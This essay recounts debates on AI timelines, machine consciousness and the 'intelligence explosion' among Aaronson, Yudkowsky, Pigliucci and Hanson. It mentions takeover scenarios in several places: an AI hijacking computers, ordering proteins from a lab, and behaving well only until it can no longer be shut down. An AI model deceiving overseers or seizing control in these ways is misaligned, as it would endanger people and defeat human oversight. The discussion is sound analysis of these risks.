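As an illustration, suppose *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 4, so that the wait is somewhere from 10 to 10,000 years. Yudkowsky's range of 10 to 100 years covers the values of *x* from 1 to 2, so it has a third of the probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that AI arrives within twenty years. Someone this uncertain can't reasonably plan as if AI will take thousands of years, even though it may.

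They also disagreed about how the discovery would happen. Yudkowsky could imagine a very small team building Friendly AI, which one viewer called the "nine people in the basement" picture. Aaronson objected that science doesn't progress that way. Another viewer supported him, arguing that Friendly AI would need a lot of new mathematics and that mathematicians all over the world build on one another's work. On another occasion, Aaronson told a correspondent that he didn't think AI had a single "key", and certainly didn't expect anyone to find one soon. The number of missing insights affects the timescale, because one could turn up in any year but a thousand would probably take a long time.

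Part of the conversation was about ants as a measure of AI's progress, and viewers disagreed about whether machines had caught up with them. One pointed out that an ant's abilities depend on its colony, so simulating a single ant proves little. Bram Cohen, who commented as a working engineer, suspected that the gap between an ant's brain and a frog's was larger than that between a frog's and a human's. If he was right, slow progress towards matching an ant was a poor guide to how long it would take to get from there to human-level AI.

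About 25 minutes in, they turned to whether an AI's goals would stay fixed. Aaronson observed that people, however intelligent, seem constantly pushed back towards certain things, such as food and sex. Yudkowsky asked why, if you can give a machine one stable value, you should expect others to creep in that you can't control. Aaronson replied that this is how humans work. One viewer suggested that this is because genes can't write a value directly into a brain that largely organises itself. That explanation supports Yudkowsky's position, since programmers might not have that limitation, but it would support it less if the AI also learned its goals through a process that its makers only partly controlled.

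They were still discussing AI at 27 and a half minutes, so if the conversation ran for the usual hour, the closing discussion of quantum mechanics took up about half of it at most. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of states, but anyone who measures it finds only one. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every result happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky considered this practically settled. Aaronson accepted the standard account of why we don't see large objects in combinations of states, but wasn't sure that it explained everything we experience. He defended the subject to a sceptical reader by pointing out that many-worlds had led physicists to quantum computing.

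Aaronson apologised to his readers in case he and Yudkowsky had agreed too much, and for not realising that the sun would set while he was speaking. Several Less Wrong readers found the conversation a little bland. One thought that Yudkowsky had repeated familiar arguments while Aaronson "fought a rearguard action", and another thought that Aaronson preferred finding points of agreement. MIRI later returned to the part about timescales, explaining when it published the transcript in 2013 that it had referred to the conversation in an article called "When Will AI Be Created?"

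### "Isn't it obvious that I'm right"

Aaronson's post drew 96 comments. The first commenter found Yudkowsky very sure of himself for someone discussing two things nobody had ever seen, strong AI and other worlds. In the seventh comment, Vladimir Levin called Yudkowsky pushy, said both subjects were pointless to debate, and added that he could sympathise with the bullies who must have beaten Yudkowsky up as a boy.

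Aaronson asked Levin to avoid insults, and wondered whether he would also side with bullies against somebody obsessed with string theory. Levin apologised for his harshness and put his complaint better. He was bothered most by the condescending "isn't it obvious that I'm right" attitude towards such speculative questions.

Aaronson admitted that this had sometimes bothered him too. But he objected to the idea that one needn't consider what a person is saying because he sounds like a know-it-all child, an "argument" people had often used on him. He said that he or Levin would probably also come across as pushy and all-knowing if they were explaining evolution to someone who didn't believe in it. Yudkowsky had the same exasperated tone because he thought many-worlds and the Singularity were as settled as evolution, though Aaronson made it clear that he disagreed.

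He was right about the inference, since Yudkowsky's tone has no bearing on whether software can improve itself. The comparison with evolution explains Yudkowsky's tone but doesn't justify it. A biologist who loses patience with a creationist can point to fossils, genetics and the agreement of nearly everyone who has studied the matter. In 2009 Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for the Singularity, as Aaronson's own doubts showed.

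Listeners can also reasonably judge how far to trust a speaker by whether he sounds less sure when the evidence is weaker. If he sounds equally certain about everything, they learn very little from his certainty, which is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence while still listening to his reasons. On the timescale he was less dogmatic than he sounded, because one to ten decades is a wide range. One viewer was pleased to hear him give any figures at all, though they were "incredibly vague".

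Levin conceded that Aaronson had a point, but maintained a smaller criticism that Yudkowsky could have treated Aaronson as the open-minded expert in quantum mechanics he was. Aaronson's reply doesn't really answer this, since Yudkowsky didn't need to address a quantum computing researcher as though he were a creationist.

Other commenters asked about Yudkowsky's qualifications and record. Stephen Harris argued that people who teach themselves miss topics a curriculum would have made them study, and have no instructor to correct their errors. John Sidles answered that university-trained scientists have gaps too, and that the self-taught Wright brothers had understood the control of an aircraft better than their academic competitors. A reader called weichi remembered Yudkowsky's plans from around 2000, including a programming language named Flare, and asked whether anything concrete had ever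 come of his ideas. According to an account Harris quoted, the Singularity Institute launched the Flare project in July 2001 and quietly shelved it within a year. Yudkowsky's record was fair to raise and more relevant than his manner, but an abandoned programming language is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Commenters also discussed the danger itself. Harris thought the worry was that an ordinary computer might turn into a monster by accident. Mitchell Porter replied that the worry was about people deliberately trying to build AI while paying too little attention to its goals, and gave the example of an AI that turns the Earth into computing hardware to optimise some function. When weichi asked how it would manage that, Porter said the quick version, in which an AI hijacks other computers and invents new technologies almost at once, was possible but unlikely. He expected people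 to hand over more and more decisions to computers until something intelligent enough took control of the whole system. Most later comments were about other things, particularly chess and whether the new search tool Wolfram Alpha was better than Google.

### The creationist guests

Just after Aaronson's comparison with evolution, a reader in effect reversed it. The reader noted that Bloggingheads.tv had recently invited some creationists, which outraged other contributors, and asked why nobody had objected in the same way to the advocates of the Singularity.

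The trouble had begun a few weeks earlier, when Science Saturday showed a conversation between Ronald Numbers, a historian of science, and Paul Nelson, a creationist who believes the Earth is only thousands of years old. Zimmer complained in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* that Numbers had never challenged Nelson about the age of the Earth. The staff called the episode a failed experiment. In late August, the linguist John McWhorter interviewed Michael Behe, a biochemist and prominent supporter of intelligent design, the theory that living things show signs of a designer and could not have evolved by natural processes alone. McWhorter began by telling Behe that his latest book was "absolutely shattering".

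McWhorter soon regretted the interview and asked the site to take it down. Wright put it back four days later, according to Christianity Today. Behe complained that removing it had sent the message that nobody could discuss the subject rationally.

Sean Carroll, a cosmologist at Caltech, and Zimmer spoke to Wright by telephone on 31 August, and both then left the site. Two more science bloggers, the astronomer Phil Plait and the biologist PZ Myers, also said that they would not appear again. Carroll explained in *Bye to Bloggingheads* (2009), on Preposterous Universe, that viewers who know a subject can judge the speakers themselves, but other viewers have to rely on their experience of the site's other conversations. He wanted to be able to assume that both speakers were worth listening to. He considered creationists crackpots and "not worthy opponents", and would have felt much the same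 if an expert biologist had questioned Behe.

Wright replied in the comments that staff had arranged both conversations without his knowledge. More than a year before, he had told them that Behe should appear only with somebody truly expert in the relevant biology. He refused to promise that no creationist would ever appear again, and said he would welcome a debate between Behe and the biologist Richard Dawkins. David Killoren, who had set up the Nelson episode, added on Preposterous Universe that a colleague had arranged the other episode without consulting him, so nobody was planning to promote creationism. He conceded that the site had "screwed up".

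Supporters of evolution were divided. A contributor to the blog The Panda's Thumb, in *Bloggingheads' business plan* (2009), thought the four were right to withdraw. In *Why I'm Staying On Bloggingheads.tv* (2009), Yudkowsky announced that he would stay. He believed Wright's apology was sincere. He also doubted that the site had a hidden religious agenda, because it had let him attack fellow atheists for being too kind to religion, as he had done with Adam Frank, and nobody there had complained. If all the firm critics of religion left, he added, only the accommodating ones would remain.

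In the comments on that post, Hanson opposed boycotts on principle. He argued that even a view with a 90 per cent chance of being wrong might be right, so we lose something if its supporters can't make their best case. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that physics journals don't publish every crank, and that physicists would stop contributing to one that did. Yudkowsky suggested sending a bright teaching assistant in jeans to debate the creationists, so that nobody would mistake the event for a dispute between equals.

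Yudkowsky might have been in difficulty if the scientists had applied their standards to him. Zimmer wanted everyone discussing science to rely on peer-reviewed work directly relevant to the subject. Yudkowsky had made most of his case in blog posts and essays, and no peer-reviewed experiment could have shown what a self-improving AI would do. Carroll's test, whether specialists take the question seriously, would also have been awkward for him, because few computer scientists in 2009 worked on intelligence explosions. Horgan, one of the regular hosts, had called the movement a cult.

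The best counterargument is that biologists had tested creationism's claims and found them false, whereas nobody had found that superhuman AI was impossible. Aaronson, who had the relevant expertise, granted that it was possible but disagreed about when it would arrive. Yudkowsky's guests and hosts had also challenged him, while McWhorter had praised Behe. Those challenges would have satisfied Wright but not Carroll, who objected to crackpots even when an expert was there to correct them.

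Scientists were also under less pressure to respond to the Singularity than to creationism, which explains their silence but doesn't justify it. Creationists were trying to get their views into American schools, as one Less Wrong commenter pointed out, and biologists had been fighting them for years. In 2009 nobody was campaigning to put the Singularity on the curriculum, so scientists who thought it was nonsense could ignore it.

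Zimmer's rule seems right for a programme that reports what science has established, but it would have excluded nearly any conversation about technology that didn't yet exist. A site could reasonably discuss the Singularity as speculation if it told viewers so. Aaronson had given that warning himself by saying how little anybody knew about the date.

### What became of the thousands of years

In the same comment thread, a reader asked Aaronson what human intelligence could do that computers were unlikely to do in the next twenty years. He answered, "Write your comment." Language models could write such a comment well before the twenty years were up.

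Levin had proposed a different sign. If, within ten years, a car could drive him downtown in rush hour while he rested with his eyes closed, the Singularity might be closer than it looked. No such car was on sale by 2019. Aaronson changed his mind during the COVID-19 pandemic because of what programs could do with text.

Aaronson revisited the conversation in December 2023, in *On being wrong about AI*, after people on Twitter had ridiculed him for it. He called it a "piss-poor performance" and said he had been wrong not to think more seriously about AI changing civilisation within the next decade. In the 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky had reacted with disbelief to his timeline of thousands of years, and Aaronson had only repeated it more firmly.

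In partial defence, Aaronson said that Yudkowsky had seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and that he himself had been right to doubt it. Instead, researchers made neural networks, programs that learn from examples, much larger, and the networks kept getting better in a way that neither man had foreseen. Aaronson's *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* adds that people in 1999 would have laughed at the suggestion that nearly all the necessary ideas already existed. In 2014 he had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and had assumed that the experts had a good reason.

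Several researchers told Aaronson in the comments that they had done no better. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of the time seemed to rule out such progress with any foreseeable method. He had thought new methods could take a hundred or even a thousand years. Another commenter wrote that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones.

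Aaronson was right that nobody had a reliable trend to extrapolate, but this was as much a reason to doubt a long wait as a short one. He recognized this by 2023, when he wrote that he had demanded proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same.

Kurzweil, whom both men had criticised, may have come out of the disagreement best. Aaronson counted him among the few who had predicted what neural networks would do, though he still found a date like 2045 absurdly precise. Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, wrote in the comments that he was similarly torn. He thought some of Kurzweil's forecasts rested on little more than a habit of extending curves, but so many had come true that he trusted them more than his own.

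By then Aaronson had taken a two-year position at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety, and his argument with Yudkowsky had moved on to how dangerous AI would be. They discussed it in a podcast, and Aaronson (2023) posted the transcript that July. Yudkowsky argued that engineers don't understand the systems they build because the systems are "grown more than built".

Aaronson gave about a 2 per cent chance to the classic scenario in which a superintelligent AI pursues some arbitrary goal and kills everyone, and a much higher chance to catastrophes in which AI merely played some part. He joked that he had calculated the 2 per cent by taking the geometric mean of the figure his rationalist friends would consider sane, about 50 per cent, and the figure all his other friends would, about 0.1 per cent. That mean is about 2.2 per cent.

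Aaronson returned to Yudkowsky's manner in a comment under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*. He wrote that Yudkowsky could be "wildly overconfident" and arrogant and still deserve "eternal credit" for seeing, decades before most people, how much it would matter to give AI the right goals. He allowed that Yudkowsky might just have made a bet, but thought he looked increasingly likely to win it.

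## Massimo Pigliucci, 2010: a disagreement about whether machines can think

Aaronson had agreed that a computer could be more intelligent than a person and doubted only that it would happen soon. When Pigliucci talked with Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv in 2010, he raised a more basic doubt about whether a computer that behaved intelligently would be thinking at all.

The site called the episode "The Great Singularity Debate". Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, had also worked as a biologist, and Singularity.FM's *Massimo Pigliucci on Story, Virtue, Character and AI* credits him with doctorates in genetics, evolutionary biology and philosophy. He already had a low opinion of the subject, having complained after a lecture on the Singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers that Chalmers refused to define intelligence and gave no reasons to believe his premises.

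### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky began with three definitions of "singularity", according to a Less Wrong reader's summary of the conversation, presumably the three schools from his 2007 essay. This was a sensible start, since Pigliucci might otherwise have argued against Kurzweil, as Horgan had.

In the essay, Yudkowsky described a modest claim and a strong claim for each school. The modest claim of Accelerating Change is that technology helps people make more technology, so we should expect more change than in the past. The Event Horizon school's modest claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction, and the Intelligence Explosion school's is that such minds could make still smarter ones. The three modest claims are compatible with each other.

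He illustrated the strong form of the Event Horizon with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to predict its next move, but you could predict that it would beat you. A warning about AI only requires predicting the outcome in this way.

The definitions seem to have made little impression on Pigliucci. In the comments under his *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011), readers directed him to the essay, and he replied that all three versions "seem nuts to me, albeit for slightly different reasons". He also couldn't see how there could be an intelligence explosion without accelerating change. He was right in the sense that an explosion is itself a very sharp acceleration, but it could begin after decades of slow or irregular progress, so evidence against Kurzweil's smooth curves isn't evidence against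 an explosion.

### Sugar and arithmetic

According to the Less Wrong summary, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can solve problems in a wide enough range of areas is intelligent, because that is what the word means. Pigliucci replied that such an AI might only be simulating intelligence. The only intelligence we know, that of humans and to a lesser extent other animals, comes with consciousness, and he soon turned the conversation to that.

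Pigliucci's main analogy was photosynthesis, the process by which plants use sunlight to make sugar. He said that scientists understand photosynthesis very well and can simulate its chemical reactions on a computer, but the simulation will never produce sugar. He argued that copying the logical structure of the process isn't enough, because making sugar also takes the right chemicals. He thought consciousness might depend on the biology of the brain in the same way. *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), a blog post by one of his critics, quotes the passage from a transcript.

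Another viewer recalled Yudkowsky answering that thinking is more like arithmetic. Simulated sugar is useless to someone who wants sugar, but a computer's answer to a sum is as good as a person's.

Someone objected that this assumes what Yudkowsky had to prove, since the dispute was about whether consciousness is more like arithmetic or more like photosynthesis. The objection is right about consciousness, but it doesn't work for intelligence, if intelligence means solving problems. A computer simulating a chess player makes real moves and can beat you. If it simulated an engineer well enough, people could build the bridges it designed.

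In the comments on his post, Pigliucci's critic argued that a computer could be conscious too. Brains obey the laws of physics, so a computer that can calculate those laws can in principle simulate a brain, and the simulation will behave just as the brain would. A biological computer would therefore have been enough to control an animal's body. If consciousness were something extra, there would have been no reason for it to evolve, so it is probably part of the computation.

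The part about behaviour is strong, though he admitted he was assuming that the laws of physics are computable. The part about consciousness is weaker because, as a commenter pointed out, evolution produces many side effects, and it may be easier to make a clever brain that is conscious than one that isn't.

A reader of Pigliucci's blog tried a thought experiment from Chalmers in which someone replaces your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same work. If your consciousness faded along the way, you would be unable to notice. The reader found this so hard to imagine that he concluded you would stay conscious throughout. Another reader replied that a chip that imitates a neuron so perfectly is practically a neuron, so the thought experiment proves nothing about real chips.

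Some of Pigliucci's readers accused him of dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body. He answered that the real dualists were people who thought they could separate the mind's "software" from its hardware. He compared a silicon mind to silicon-based life. Silicon's chemistry is much more limited than carbon's, he said, which doesn't rule out such life but means nobody should take it for granted.

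### What the risk argument needs

The two men were discussing at least three questions at once: whether a machine can be conscious, whether it can have a human kind of mind, and whether it can outperform people at things like science, planning and persuasion.

Yudkowsky's case for danger depends only on a yes to the question about performance and on his separate claim that the machine's goals are likely to be bad for us. Pigliucci's view of the inner life of machines, like Lanier's objection from consciousness, could be entirely right without reducing the danger. A machine without a human kind of mind would be more dangerous, because we couldn't count on it to have anything like human sympathy.

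One viewer thought Pigliucci was fixated on whether a computer could have human intelligence, and that he treated his doubts about this as doubts about machine intelligence in general. The viewer pointed out that hardly anybody expects an AI to be exactly like a human.

Pigliucci did have a good reason to ask about consciousness. Kurzweil expected people to upload their minds, and if the computer isn't conscious, the person who uploads dies. Pigliucci thought the person would die even if the copy was conscious, and asked one reader whether he would commit suicide if he knew that an identical twin would survive him. The subject apparently came up in the dialogue too. A reader remembered Yudkowsky arguing that particles of the same kind are indistinguishable, so a perfect copy of someone would be indistinguishable from the original, and Pigliucci answering that personal identity exists only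 on a larger scale. Whether a copy is the same person matters to anyone who hopes to be uploaded, but has little to do with whether an AI might kill people.

Consciousness would matter for risk if machines couldn't become very capable without it. That the two go together in humans is weak evidence for this, because humans and the other intelligent animals are related and have similar brain cells. It isn't clear that Pigliucci believed capable machines would need consciousness. A commenter called Richard, who read the quoted passage in 2013, couldn't tell whether Pigliucci thought a computer could behave just like a brain. If it could, Richard wrote, biology was irrelevant to the Singularity, since the computer could do whatever people do, including develop AI. *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* treats Pigliucci as agnostic on this question, and so as not having much to say about the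 Singularity.

Pigliucci came closer to the subject of danger when, according to one viewer, he suggested that an AI might look at its own goals and spontaneously decide to change them. The viewer called this a "trope" in which the machine's spirit examines its program from outside. The criticism seems fair, since an AI would have to judge its goals by some standard, and that standard would itself be part of the program. Even if the suggestion is true, it isn't very reassuring, because an AI that could drop bad goals for no particular reason could also drop good ones.

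After Chalmers's lecture, Pigliucci had written that the easiest protection was to unplug the machines. The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper contained the counterargument that an AI might behave well while people could still shut it down.

### The demand for evidence

Pigliucci made his case more carefully in writing. In his April 2011 essay on Kurzweil, he complained that the diagrams in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* either contained no data or lined up events that Kurzweil had chosen arbitrarily, such as the origin of reptiles and the invention of art. As a biologist, he denied that evolution had been speeding up over billions of years. He doubted that anyone could measure "technological change" on a single scale, since the speed of microprocessors is only one part of it. He also quoted Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that by 2010 computers would disappear into people's clothing and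 write images directly onto their retinas.

These are good objections to Kurzweil, but several readers told Pigliucci that they didn't address the intelligence explosion. One said he had argued only against "the silliest person in the room". That reader suspected that Yudkowsky was wrong too, but couldn't find the faulty step in his argument and hoped Pigliucci would look for it. Pigliucci replied that he would look into it further, but that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room.

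His last argument applies to Yudkowsky as well. He asked why, if technological civilisations tend to produce a Singularity, one elsewhere hasn't already transformed the universe. He called this the "Pigliucci paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens, and thought it might be decisive. It isn't, because there may be no other civilisations near enough for us to notice. The argument does make it hard to believe both that intelligent life is common and that it usually builds machines that spread through space. But an AI could be a disaster for one planet without ever leaving it.

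In the comments, Pigliucci said enthusiasts assume that intelligence is a single thing measurable on a simple scale, and that it is entirely a matter of computation. He thought people might develop AI, though this was far from certain, and that AI might or might not be able to design better AI. If it could, he thought the improvement would very likely reach a limit. He objected to people confidently asserting what was so far "pure speculation", but insisted that he wasn't calling any of it impossible.

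This was a reasonable complaint in 2011. No program had come close to improving itself in the way Yudkowsky described, and showing that something is possible in principle doesn't show that anybody will manage it. But the complaint supports uncertainty, not confidence that nothing will happen. An intelligence explosion doesn't have to continue forever to be dangerous, and Pigliucci gave no reason to think that the limits are close to the human level. If intelligence is many separate abilities, a phrase like "a million times more intelligent" may mean very little, but a machine much better than people at the abilities that bring power would still be dangerous.

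One of Pigliucci's readers objected that however fast an AI thinks, it has to do experiments to learn about the world, and it has to build and test each new version of itself. Pigliucci, as a scientist, could have used this objection against Yudkowsky. The reader thought it refuted the idea of a Singularity. It seems more likely that these steps would slow one down, by an amount that depends on how much testing the AI can do in software. A slowdown would still matter, because speed was a large part of what worried Yudkowsky.

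### Who missed the point

Less Wrong viewers mostly blamed Pigliucci for the failure to engage. One found the conversation entertaining but not very enlightening. This viewer said Pigliucci kept returning to photosynthesis, which at least made sense as an analogy for consciousness, while Yudkowsky kept explaining why it didn't make sense for intelligence. The viewer wished Yudkowsky had forced Pigliucci to say which of the two he meant. Another viewer found Pigliucci's views so confused that they gave him a headache.

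Pigliucci's own readers were more divided. Ian Pollock told Pigliucci that he had won "in a rhetorical sense" but didn't seem to get it at all. Another reader had felt the same way about Yudkowsky. Pollock then conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't got his ideas across either, and said that the two had played "burden-of-proof hot potato" and barely talked about the Singularity. MIRI nevertheless described the transcript in its title as being about the intelligence explosion.

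Pollock suggested that next time they agree on a rough definition of intelligence first. Pigliucci could then accept for the sake of argument that a mind depends only on what a brain does, and look for mistakes in the rest of Yudkowsky's reasoning. This was good advice, and Yudkowsky could similarly have granted that no machine would ever be conscious. Judging by the viewers' accounts, he instead defined intelligence in a way that made consciousness irrelevant, but still argued about consciousness.

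One viewer was pleased that the conversation had brought the traditional sceptics' movement into contact with Less Wrong, and thought that Pigliucci had clearly enjoyed himself. But Pigliucci (2013) still described the Singularity and related ideas as "borderline pseudoscience" in *LessWrong on morality and logic*.

The following year, Pigliucci (2014) replied to Chalmers at length in *Mind uploading*. In a passage quoted by IEET, he relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who distinguished specialised "modular" mental processes from "global" ones and thought that only the modular ones were computational in a strong sense. Pigliucci counted consciousness among the global processes. If global processes also include thinking that draws on everything a person knows, Fodor's view is relevant to risk, because a machine that couldn't think that way would probably be a poor scientist or strategist.

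### Since then

Pigliucci's readers were still arguing about this in March 2013, under a guest post by Neumann (2013), *The Heuristics of the Hyperhuman*. One pointed out that the Singularity requires only a machine smarter than we are, not a conscious one. Another thought that machines had a very long way to go. He cited a Google system that had learned from millions of videos but could identify only 15.8 per cent of images when choosing from about 20,000 categories. That was some 3,000 times better than guessing, but far worse than a person would expect to do with everyday objects.

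Today's AI systems, which run on silicon, write software, prove new theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, and they do many of these tasks better than nearly everyone. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a machine can solve problems across many areas without a biological brain, and developers didn't have to find out whether the machines were conscious to build them. None of this shows that an intelligence explosion will follow.

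Whether AI systems are conscious is still an open question. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers it intractable for now if asked directly, because there is no theory of consciousness that all scientists accept. Pigliucci's position has serious defenders. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

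## The Hanson–Yudkowsky live debate, 2011

Hanson accepted most of what Pigliucci had disputed. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, expected machines to take over much of society's thinking within a century, and was glad that somebody was working on the risks. But he doubted foom, and Yudkowsky considered him by far its strongest critic.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for about ninety minutes on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The event was private, but Hanson linked to a crude audio recording on his blog four days later, and a better video soon followed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains a full transcript.

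### The blog exchange of 2008

The blogger Scott Alexander recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers had followed the two men's earlier argument on Overcoming Bias. In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that could improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

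The next day Hanson offered a real example. Douglas Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals video conferencing, email and linked documents. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as UberTool would. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

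Yudkowsky answered that much depends on how directly a project's output feeds back into the project. A better computer mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system that does the programming.

Yudkowsky fitted this into a general theory of "optimization power", the ability to hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Natural selection has this ability, since it produced cats, which combining atoms at random would never do. Human engineers have much more of it and can design in an afternoon what evolution would need millions of years to produce. Evolution improved as a designer only rarely, when something like sexual reproduction appeared, whereas an AI could keep making itself a better designer. Hanson objected that the theory rested on a handful of events, most of them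 so long ago that we know little about them. He preferred economists' models of growth, which had been tested in many settings.

Kaj Sotala, who summarised the arguments for the book, reported both men's rough estimates of the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson's was less than 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's was more than 10 per cent. The difference matters a lot for deciding how many people should work on the problem, but even Hanson's estimate could justify having some.

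### The motion

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson argued against it. The two had apparently debated how to word the claim beforehand, and Yudkowsky began by admitting that he had forgotten the wording.

The motion was easier to defend than foom, because an AI company that ended up with a third of the world economy would prove Yudkowsky right about the motion even if it took twenty years. Hanson pointed out that Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. But both men spent most of the evening on a much more extreme case, in which a machine goes from knowing almost nothing to running the world in a few weeks.

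Yudkowsky used most of his opening five minutes to distinguish his views from Kurzweil's. He asked who already knew the difference between Kurzweil's "singularity" and his institute's, and few people raised their hands. He said that if the founders had foreseen what would happen to the word, they would have called themselves the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". His time ran out just after he described his scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement".

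### Yudkowsky's case

In this scenario, a small team finds some deep insights into intelligence, combines them with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. One team could manage this only if the number of missing insights weren't very large. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, and was sure that it was neither one nor a thousand. He admitted that this was mostly intuition, formed by reading cognitive science textbooks and thinking about how much they left unexplained.

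Yudkowsky had better evidence from biology. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built complicated new machinery in the human brain. The two species have nearly the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans, yet only humans do science. He inferred that a fairly small change in a mind's architecture, or design, can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

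He also argued that one large mind can do more than a crowd of small ones. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. Humans can share ideas only by talking, whereas an AI could add computing power directly to a single mind. This mattered to his case because the machine in the basement would have to outdo everyone else combined.

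Yudkowsky also made an argument about speed. He picked up his laptop and said that it ran at two billion cycles a second, against about two hundred for the brain. He said a mind that ran a million times faster than ours would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through all the time since Socrates in about eight hours. The correct figure is about 21 hours, though the error hardly affects his argument. The comparison of laptop and brain is more misleading, because a brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, so we can't tell from the two figures how quickly a laptop could think.

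An audience member objected that however fast an AI could think, it would need mines and tank plants to fight a war, and would have to wait for them to be built like everybody else. Yudkowsky replied with a story about two aliens watching the first humans. One alien is unimpressed because humans can't consciously control their ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, and so can't grow new limbs or spit venom. But humans built their own factories, much faster than evolution had produced ribosomes.

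Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might do something similar by working out how proteins fold, emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receiving the finished proteins within 72 hours. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that wait would seem to last about 8,000 years. AI programs have since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and this has not produced a new industrial base. But Yudkowsky was imagining a machine that could also design whatever it set out to build.

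Hanson said that he too would be afraid of a box with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation, but he wanted to know how it would get that capacity.

### Hanson's case

Hanson answered that a mind is like a city. Someone who thought New York's subways and streets were in the wrong places could build a better-planned city in the desert, but hardly anyone would move there, because New York is valuable mainly for its people and the thousands of particular things they do. He thought that a mind's power likewise comes mostly from "content", meaning everything it knows and all its routines and strategies, so a new AI in a basement would start with almost none and would have to compete with a world that had been accumulating it for a very long time.

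He supported this with what economists know about innovation. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through many small steps. Improvements also come faster when many people can contribute them, as users do with a popular programming language. Yudkowsky guessed that Jane Street had its own language, but someone in the audience said it was "esoteric", not proprietary. Hanson granted that a specialised tool has advantages, but said it has fewer people to improve it.

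Hanson's main comparison was with earlier leaps in growth. Growth had become a hundred or more times faster on three occasions, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through their neighbours copying and marrying them. With industry, other countries could copy the leaders and trade with them. If the gains were shared more equally each time, those from the next leap might be fairly widely shared too. But this trend has only three points, and Hanson later called it useful but weak evidence.

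Hanson also cited Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that Yudkowsky admired. Eurisko could modify itself, but its improvement slowed and then stopped. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge, and began a project called Cyc, in which people typed in facts about the world by hand. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had worked on Cyc for fifteen years, and it still didn't seem to work even as well as Eurisko. Hanson said that Cyc might not have enough knowledge yet.

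Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, because "it needs more" can excuse almost any failure. But Cyc's failure shows only that typing in facts is a poor way to give a machine knowledge, not that machines can do without knowledge.

### Chimpanzees and secrets

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about chimpanzees. Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned. He said chimpanzees do no useful work in our economy mainly because, like most animals, they won't take orders. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, and Hanson answered that plenty of jobs in a laboratory don't require much intelligence.

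It was a good joke, but Hanson hadn't answered the question, which was about making discoveries. His better reply was that one important change in the past doesn't mean there are more to come. He said the machine in the basement would need further advantages over humans as large as the one humans had over chimpanzees, and asked how many of those remained to be found.

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between saying that minds vastly better than ours were out of reach and saying that many people would build them together. An audience member asked whether you could take over the world with an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future. Hanson had no doubt that you could. Yudkowsky held up his mobile phone and asked about something that size, and Hanson said "Probably". So they agreed that machines that powerful were possible but disagreed about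 whether one group would have them long before everyone else.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well AI projects could keep secrets. Yudkowsky said that AI projects mostly wrote their own code, and that companies either published their research or kept it to themselves. He couldn't think of an industry in which a few firms shared secrets only with one another. Hanson replied that secrets leak anyway. He said a company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that its employees will carry ideas to its rivals, because it will also gain ideas from outside. Yudkowsky pointed out that the National Security Agency manages to keep secrets. He said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

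Hanson explained that one team's lead would depend on how many insights AI needs. If it needs many small ones, one team may have thirty that its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty of their own, so nobody gets far ahead. One team could get far ahead if a single idea makes nearly all the difference, because one team is likely to have it first.

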